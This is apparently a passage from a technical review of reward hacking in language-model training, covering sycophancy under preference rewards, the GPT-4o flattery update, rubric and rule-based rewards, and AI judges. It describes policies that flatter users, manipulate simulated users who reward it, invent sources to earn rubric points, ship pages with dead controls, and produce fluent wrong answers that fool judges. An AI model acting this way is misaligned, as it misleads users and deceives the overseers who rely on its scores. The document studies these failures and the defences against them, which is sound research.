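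If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the average gap in score follows from their choices. Let $P$ be the probability that raters choose a given agreeing answer over a given correcting one. The gap is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{agrees}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{corrects}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right],$$

where the average on the right covers all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. Because of the logarithm, a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose, for example, that raters choose nine in ten agreeing answers over any correction 55% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is absurd, only 2% of the time. The average gap is $0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 3.89$, or about −0.21 points, so weak optimisation reduces flattery even though raters usually favour it.

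Stronger optimisation reverses this. If half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, the share falls to 49.6% at a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 10$, but rises to 52% at $\beta = 1$ and 87% at $\beta = 0.1$. The share rises because training soon eliminates the absurd answers, and the plausible flattery that remains scores higher than the corrections. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained policy, would expect stronger optimisation to reduce agreement.

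To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a user's mistake and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ made flattery more common on these questions and rarer on the others. This is evidence against the claim that preference training always produces flattery, but an overall average can hide the questions on which it does.

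### Paid raters and users

A user is often a worse judge of the answer to their prompt than an independent rater, who may recognise a misconception that the user believes. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more flattery when people rate answers to their own prompts. Independent raters can still share the user's mistake, or favour a supportive answer out of politeness.

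A policy can also exploit differences between users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved appropriately towards the rest. A small minority is enough because the policy can adapt its behaviour to clues in each conversation. Filtering out harmful answers with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how many real people would reward it.

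On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, OpenAI explained that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping flattery in check. A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point below an honest one on the main reward but two points above it on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer's lead is

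$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1.$$

Training favours honesty when $w$ is below one third and flattery when it is above, so a small change in the weights can reverse what the policy learns.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". Users rate an answer within moments, before they can see the results of following its advice, so the problem came partly from their ignorance of later consequences. The tests before release had the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it because tests with users were favourable. Those users judged by the same immediate impressions that the new reward measured. This account relies on OpenAI's own diagnosis. Comparing two training runs, with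 and without the users' ratings, would give stronger evidence.

### Rankings by public vote

Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two language models, ranks the models by their share of wins, and its comparisons also trained one of Wen and colleagues' reward models. Voters write their own prompts, so they are the kind of judge that Shapira and colleagues expect to favour flattery most. They don't know which models they are comparing, so they can't favour a company, but this doesn't help them recognise a false answer.

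A high Arena rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to optimise for it. In April 2025 Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the version it released. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. The released version later ranked far lower. Both versions came from the same model family, so much of the difference in rank presumably came from conversational style.

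However, voters don't always choose the longer, more heavily formatted answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test for reward models from Arena votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. Researchers can use these votes to check whether a reward model follows people's judgement when style favours the other answer.

### How far controlling for style goes

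Preference training does improve answers in important ways. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data and found that, other things being equal, raters favoured both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model also made flattery rarer in some of their tests. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, preference-based training made answers much more accurate.

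Researchers can also remove part of the effect of style from a ranking. Arena's operators do this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula. If $\theta_i$ is the strength of model $i$, and $x_i$ records the length of its answer and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big).$$

The votes determine both the strengths and $\gamma$, the effect of each feature. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. For example, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons against a rival has a lead of 0.41 points. If the formula attributes 0.30 points of this lead to longer answers, the adjusted lead is 0.11, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

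This adjustment can remove too much. Some answers are longer because they contain more information, and the formula counts part of that benefit as style. The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only features that someone thought to count. A developer who no longer gains from length can still gain from tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns of the same problem in training, where correcting a reward model for length alone can redirect optimisation towards flattery and expressed confidence.

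Fein and colleagues tried a correction inside the reward model that doesn't require a formula for the effect of length. They subtracted the average internal activations for concise answers from those for long-winded ones, which gave a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length one. They then removed that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every answer before the reward model computed its score:

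$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The same method also reduced the penalty for hedging. Correcting for length hardly changed average accuracy on a general benchmark, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical benefit was small. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the share of right choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

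Fein and colleagues could not use this correction to reduce flattery, meaning agreement with users' mistakes, without side effects such as making the reward models agree less with users who were right. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a direction that represents only agreement does not contain information about whether the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues derive a more precise remedy, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing flattery on a prompt is

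$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right),$$

with both averages over the starting policy's answers. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of 0.19 points would keep the share of agreeing answers at 50% instead of 87%. But to apply it, developers have to know which prompts contain a false belief. They can find that out for common misconceptions, but not from preference data on questions where the raters share the user's mistake.

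## Limits of rewards built from written rules, rubrics and tests

Shapira and colleagues' penalty adds a rule against one fault to a learned reward. In rule-based rewards, such rules determine more of the score, or all of it, but developers still need a way to check whether an answer follows them. To check this, DeepMind used a classifier trained on raters' judgements, OpenAI used a language model that reads each answer, and DeepSeek used programs that compare an answer with a known solution or run tests.

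### Asking raters about one rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions and can search the web. The researchers divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Each rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers then trained a classifier to estimate the probability that Sparrow broke a rule, given the conversation and the text of the rule.

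In reinforcement learning, they added the average rule score to the score from a preference-based reward model, after putting both on a common scale. To pick the best of several candidate replies, they multiplied instead:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $r$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $q_i$ is the probability that the reply follows rule $i$. Suppose a reply almost certainly breaks one of 23 rules ($q = 0.01$) and follows the rest. A plain average of the rule scores falls to 0.96, and the geometric mean in this formula to 0.82. With either one, the reply can still outscore others if raters like it enough.

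Narrow questions made raters' verdicts more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.53 on specific rules and 0.37 on a single rule against harmful statements. With the same data, a classifier trained on the specific rules scored a conversation with a violation as riskier than one without 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general harm classifier. Raters who tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

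### Propositions and rubric items

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced the raters' verdicts with those of a language model. They wrote short propositions about how OpenAI's models should handle unsafe requests, such as "Response contains a short apology", and a grader model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each was true of an answer. The total reward was

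$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{pref}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ comes from a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness. To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a language model write four answers of known rank to each prompt, then chose weights that put better answers at least one point above worse ones. They needed human labels for only 518 answers, which they used to improve the grader's instructions.

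Members of the team then judged the trained policies' answers without knowing which policy had written them.

| Training data or reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With raters' safety comparisons added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With the rule-based reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into a single F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rule-based reward and 91.7 for raters' comparisons. The gain comes entirely from fewer unnecessary refusals. On unsafe prompts from a public collection of chats, the policy trained on raters' comparisons was safer, at 99.8% against 96.0% for the rule-based reward. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal might prefer the policy trained on comparisons.

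Rules did make mistakes easier to repair. When users were at risk of self-harm, some raters had favoured answers that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. The first policy trained on raters' safety comparisons refused every safe request in the test, because the data had too few comparisons in which raters preferred another answer to such a refusal. Correcting either problem meant changing or collecting data, whereas a developer can edit a rule and apply it to every answer at once.

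Rubric rewards extend this method to medicine, science and other subjects where a question may have many good answers. Each prompt has its own checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$R = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

The grader sets $s_i$ to 1 if item $i$ applies to the answer and to 0 otherwise. Items that describe faults have negative weights, and clipping keeps the total between 0 and 1. Developers can trace every point in this total to a stated reason, unlike with a single preference score.

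### Programs that check the answer

DeepSeek also removed the grader's judgement when training R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. A program compared the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran its code against tests. Another check rewarded the required format. The company's 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*, explains that it avoided neural reward models because a policy may exploit them during large-scale training and because retraining them takes extra resources. R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

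DeepSeek did use preference-based reward models to train R1 itself on general requests. According to a later version of the report, it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

### An invented source that earns every point

Suppose a user asks how many people in a small country have a certain disease. The rubric gives four points for naming a source, four for stating a figure and two for plain language. An answer that invents a ministry report and a figure earns all ten points, a reward of 1, the same as an answer with a real report and the right figure. An answer that says plainly that the model has no reliable figure earns only the two points for plain language, a reward of 0.2. Suppose the starting policy gives this last answer 95% of the time and invents a report and a figure the other 5%. The optimal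 policy at $\beta = 0.2$ then invents them 74% of the time.

The grader made no mistake, since the answer does name a source and state a figure. It helps to divide the total error as follows, with $R_{\text{rubric}}$ for the score that a perfect grader would give:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R^{*} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{rubric}})}_{\text{grading error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{rubric}} - R^{*})}_{\text{rubric error}}.$$

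The example shows only rubric error. This resembles rater error, except that the rubric's author was the one who lacked knowledge, and had to decide what to reward before seeing the answers.

The author might now subtract ten points if the source does not exist or does not contain the figure. This repairs the rubric but makes grading harder. A grader with no web access and no reference answer can only guess from how the citation looks. If it catches an invented source with probability $c$, the invented answer earns $1-c$ on average. Admitting ignorance earns 0.2, which is more only if $c$ is above 80%. A bigger penalty would not lower this threshold, because the clip prevents the reward from going below zero.

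Giving three points for admitting ignorance would raise the reward for the honest answer, but the policy could then get those points by claiming ignorance on questions it could have answered with some effort.

An answer can also make up for failing an important item by meeting easier ones. For example, a rubric might give five points for the right dose of a medicine and two points for each of five easier items. An answer with the wrong dose and all the easier items scores 10 out of 15, while one with the right dose and two easier items scores 9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* discusses grouping items as an alternative, so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group.

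### Cases the author did not foresee

Glaese and colleagues looked for gaps in their own rules by asking raters to get the model to say anything harmful. At least 19 of 566 conversations exposed a harm that none of the specific rules covered. The instructions listed those rules as examples, which may have steered raters towards harms the researchers already knew about.

Some harms are visible only across many conversations. Glaese and colleagues gave their chatbot, Sparrow, a rule against stereotypes, but a chatbot can follow such a rule in every reply and still favour stereotypes overall. They measured this bias with questions too ambiguous to answer, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (always choosing the stereotype). Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently because Sparrow became less willing to say that it didn't know.

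Broad principles cover more cases but leave more to the grader's judgement. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare answers using written principles about avoiding harm, then trained a reward model on its choices. Policies overtrained on this reward were too harsh with people who made harmful requests, and most of their replies to such requests included boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Both habits are plausible exaggerations of harmlessness. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and averaged over 16 principles when labelling each comparison, but they could make the rewrites only after seeing the problem.

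More exact rules lead to a different kind of evasion. *CogEvol* (2026), a company's report on models that produce slides and interactive web pages for lessons, describes a reward with geometric rules about charts. The policy started to imitate charts with styled text, which those rules did not cover, so the developers added a penalty for fake charts. This was one of several changes they made over five versions of the rules, and each change closed a loophole that had just appeared during training.

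### Items the grader cannot judge

Raters had to judge whether an excerpt from a web page supported an answer from the chatbot Sparrow. They saw at most 500 characters of the page and, as Glaese and colleagues acknowledge, often lacked the knowledge or context to tell. They judged 78% of the answers with evidence to be plausible and supported, but a false answer can also be supported, for example by a forum post that repeats the claim. Sparrow often found convincing pages to back up medical advice that its rules prohibited.

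A language model used in place of human raters also makes errors. In OpenAI's experiments, the smallest grader judged 44% of propositions correctly and the largest 94%. With a small grader, the policy mainly learned to refuse.

*MetaRubric* (2026) reports tests in which a grader still awarded points after the researchers deleted the content that was supposed to earn them. Even a small undeserved award can reverse the effect of training on an answer. Many developers generate several answers to a prompt, then train the model to make those scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the third is above the average of 0.55, so it becomes more likely. If 0.1 of its score was undeserved, it should have scored 0.5, which is below the corrected average of 0.525, and become less likely.

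Similar exploitation can occur without training the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose developers revised its prompt to raise its score from an AI judge. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is one incident in one product, but it shows why developers need a measure that the optimiser does not use.

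### What happens when a policy optimises a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured grading error and rubric error separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One set of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly credited about 10% of medical items and 20% of science items before training. The other used GPT-OSS-120B, which wrongly credited about 5%. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training.

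Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three stronger models rejected it. The table gives the share of new credit that was wrong.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

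The weak grader's scores kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so using a larger policy did not prevent it.

The grader gave undeserved credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted answers that met only part of a rubric item, treated implied claims as if they had been stated, or gave credit for being on the right topic. The better grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

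Comparing answers with three expensive models at every stage is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that uses only the policy. They show it the rubric, let it write answers, and then calculate how probable those answers would have been without the rubric. Their measure is the average difference in log-probability per token:

$$\Delta = \overline{\log \pi(y\mid x)} - \overline{\log \pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})}.$$

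As the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. It peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores, so it was a usable guide to when to stop training. But those scores also come from the rubric, so $\Delta$ may not reflect damage that the rubric doesn't mention.

This damage was substantial. On medical questions, the researchers compared the policy trained with the better grader against its starting point. The three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

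The rubrics' weights may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the grader to check correctness or the absence of a fault made up 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence items that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. By rough arithmetic, the gain on presence items added about 13 points out of 100 to the total score. Failing every correctness and fault item would have lowered it by only about 4 points.

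Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Even though physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, items that check whether an answer includes particular content account for 76% of the weight.

The preference for the starting policy comes from AI models, which might penalise long answers more than patients or doctors would. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the models agreed with human experts on individual rubric items about as well as experts agreed with each other, but they did not check agreement on overall quality. They also trained each configuration only once, and their analysis of the weights shows only a correlation. Increasing the weight on faults and repeating the training would test the explanation directly.

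Other researchers have proposed changes to the rubrics themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests leaving out a random selection of items at each step so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. Dropping items may reduce the reward from exploiting a particular loophole, but it cannot penalise invented sources if no item covers them.

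### Teaching pages that looked finished

The web pages in *CogEvol* include simulations and games for students to operate. At first, the reward relied on an AI model's ratings of screenshots. When the developers tried to improve the games by giving them the largest share of the training data, the score for games fell by 12.1 points out of 100. The policy had learned to produce attractive opening screens with controls that did not work.

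The developers then added a program that opens each page in a browser, operates its controls and records what changes. The program first records the page without touching it and subtracts any changes that occur, so that animations that run by themselves earn no credit. The developers repeated the training from the same starting model with the same data, and the score for games rose by 5.8 points.

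They had also trained a larger model with the old reward. Its score on games appeared to fall by 9.7 points when judged from screenshots, but fell by 36 points, to 18.8 out of 100, under the revised scoring. The same model trained with the new reward scored 57.6.

The developers give zero to any page on which every control they can test fails to respond. The browser test accounts for a quarter of the total weight, so with a weighted average alone, a page that did nothing but was otherwise perfect would still have scored 0.75.

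The developers checked the revised reward against a human rater's scores for 128 pages, some working and some broken. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25. The developers attribute the gap mainly to the rater's greater use of low scores. The reward gave zero to 18 pages because they didn't work, but the rater gave some credit to 13 of them, presumably for the parts that looked complete. The rater's average for the 18 pages was still only 0.32 out of 5.

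An unfinished page can reasonably earn partial credit in an evaluation, but using that credit as a reward can encourage a policy to produce more unfinished pages. Agreement with human ratings also gave little indication of how much the browser test mattered, since adding it together with checks on how pages looked on smaller screens raised the rank correlation only from 0.741 to 0.749.

The company evaluated its own product, and its benchmark uses the same scoring as the training reward. In its small separate tests with people, 6 of 24 pages were unusable before the change and 3 of 30 afterwards, on somewhat different prompts. The browser test detects whether a control changes something, but not whether the change makes sense, and it skips controls that need complicated gestures.

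### Where a check is enough

DeepSeek's argument for checkable rewards is strongest when passing the check is all developers want. If a mathematics problem has one numerical answer and the answer key is right, a wrong number earns no reward, however persuasive the working. Nobody has to follow the reasoning, so a rater's ignorance of mathematics cannot affect the reward. This is a large advantage over rewards based on human preferences, and the rise in R1-Zero's competition results shows how much training with checkable rewards can achieve.

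The advantage of a rule-based reward extends only to the final answer it checks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages because the reward did not depend on readability. This makes it less useful to a student who wants an explanation as well as a correct answer. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

Tests of computer programs give weaker protection. If a faulty program fails on a fraction $f$ of possible inputs, it passes $k$ randomly chosen tests with probability

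$$(1-f)^k.$$

A program that fails on 10% of inputs has about a 3% chance of passing 34 tests, the average number in the dataset that Wen and colleagues used, but a program that fails on 1% has a 71% chance. Optimisation therefore favours faults that the tests miss. Wen and colleagues created an extreme case by basing the reward on only the two simplest tests. More tests would make rare faults easier to catch, but as Wahi points out, a test suite checks only some of a specification's requirements, so a program can pass every test of its output and still use far too much memory.

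Graded rules work well for behaviour that people can describe completely and recognise at a glance, such as a short refusal that doesn't lecture the user. Mu and colleagues chose their task for this reason and expect more difficulty with qualities such as how good an essay is. They suggest using rules for the easily stated requirements and a preference-based reward model for the rest. On medical questions, however, the reward model would then have to cover whether the advice is true, and raters may be no better able to judge that than the rubric's author was to specify it.

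## AI judges in place of human raters

Developers often have a language model score medical advice, essays and other answers that no program can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, explain why people cannot keep up with the scoring. Training produces far more outputs than anyone can read, each output takes longer to check as models write longer chains of reasoning, and some tasks are now so hard that experts need help to find mistakes.

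### What a judge still lacks

An AI judge can reduce two of the four kinds of ignorance. It can read a long story in seconds, so lack of time need not limit it, and it can draw on more knowledge of most subjects than a typical paid rater has. But it was trained on much of the same text as the policy, so both may have learned the same false claim.

An AI judge still sees only what developers give it. If the policy discards an error message, a judge that reads the log will miss it, just as a person would. It also cannot wait a year to find out whether business advice worked. Developers can even recreate the time pressure that human raters face by asking for a one-word verdict, which prevents the judge from reasoning before it answers.

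Some exploits of AI judges are superficial. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that trivial strings of text could get strong judges to accept wrong answers. A person would reject such answers on sight, and developers can train a judge to ignore the strings once they know about them. A fluent solution with one wrong step is harder to deal with because it has no such string to filter out.

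### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou studied these convincing errors with GSM8K, school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then scored them without seeing the answer key, which Zhou used only to measure the results. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with answers to the same problem that it had rejected, and used DPO to make the accepted ones more likely.

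On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou kept the original model as the judge and tested it on 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The accepted wrong answers had also become shorter on average, so the policy was not exploiting a preference for longer answers.

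In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO alone.

The possible size of this gap depends on the policy's accuracy. Let $A$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false positive rate. Then

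$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-A)f - A(1-t) \;\le\; 1-A.$$

The two terms are the averages $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $\bar{E}^{-}$ from Lang and colleagues' theory, with the judge in place of the rater. The limit is arithmetic, since acceptance cannot exceed 100%. The experiments measure how close training comes to it.

| Policy | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap | Wrong answers accepted after training |
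|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |

The large gaps come from policies that Zhou deliberately weakened by turning off their step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap was much smaller, but the judge still accepted over half of the remaining wrong answers. A small gap can therefore occur because mistakes are rare, even if the judge is bad at finding them.

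### Other judges accept the same mistakes

Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B, from 57% to 77% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, and from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The policy had learned to make mistakes that several models accepted, though the effect on Llama was modest.

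When Gemma was both policy and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of the five training runs and did not rise in the other two.

Selection alone can have a similar effect. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. When Zhou drew one program per problem at random, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose from the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

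### Making the judge answer first

When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible to the judge throughout.

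A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it reaches the same wrong answer itself, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its error rate on those problems. This judge solved 93% of them, which limited its false positive rate to 7%. The measured rate was lower because two wrong solutions seldom agree.

Zhou attributes the original failure to anchoring, meaning that the answer shown to the judge influenced the judge's own answer. Some of the improvement may have come from letting the judge reason at greater length. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens, and its reply format put the score before the explanation. In the runs with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved each problem first had 2,048 tokens.

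The method also prevented the exploitation when used as a training reward. In three runs where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

However, the judge must be able to solve the problem. On the coding task, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice. If the judge makes the same mistake as the policy, its own answer will make the policy's answer look correct.

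### Stronger judges, and a sum that does not add up

In Zhou's main experiment, the same model wrote and judged the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate judges that stayed fixed during training to test whether exploitation depends on the judge's ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of a set of GSM8K problems, respectively. Wang paired them with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. Each judge read a problem and a solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The reward increased with the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

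The table shows the results for the smaller policy. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
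| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |

With the larger policy, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 54% of wrong answers at this stage. Its acceptance rate therefore ranged from 47 to 54%, compared with 76 to 99% for the other judges. Using a better judge limited the damage, but the rate was still two to three times its original level.

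Size is only a rough guide to a judge's quality. Within each family, the larger judge did better, but the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with very different results. A test before training would not have fully predicted the results either, since three of the judges in the table started with nearly the same false positive rate and finished with rates between 76% and 89%.

None of the 12 pairings raised the policy's average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. To check whether the training could improve the policies at all, Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Its failure to improve may have had nothing to do with the judges, but its steep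 decline under the weakest judges still needs explaining.

Accuracy on the training outputs rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, which a developer might have taken as a sign that the policies were learning. When Wang examined four of these pairings, most of the rise came from the policy sampling its most likely answer more often, and that answer was right about as often as before.

One solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted concerned three people drawing pictures. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, then finished with

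$$5 + 8 + 28 = 31.$$

The total is 41. The judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1. An AI system classified 220 accepted answers, and the first mistake was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Most were ordinary wrong solutions, written fluently and confidently.

The evidence suggests that a judge's ability matters more than its lead over the policy. The smaller policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead. Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and Wang tested only one judge smaller than its policy.

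Wang also found less transfer between judges than Zhou had. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly ever gained an advantage with a small Llama judge, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges transferred only partly.

All of Wang's judges answered without reasoning, and no judge in either study had more than 14 billion parameters. Leading models would presumably catch the error of adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. But reasoning may not remove the problem on harder tasks. Wang cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues that trained policies with reasoning judges on tasks without checkable answers. The policies did well under a stronger judge, partly by producing adversarial outputs.

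### Why several judges count as fewer

Developers can try to protect the reward from exploitation by accepting an answer only if several judges all approve it. This works well when the judges make unrelated mistakes, but less well when the same features lead them all to approve a bad answer.

Suppose that half of all wrong answers look sound. Each of three judges accepts 90% of these and 10% of the other wrong answers, so each has a false positive rate of 50%. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of wrong answers. In fact they all accept

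$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^3 \approx 36.5\%.$$

Training then makes the problem worse by teaching the policy to produce wrong answers that look sound. Once all its wrong answers look sound, the three judges together accept 73% of them.

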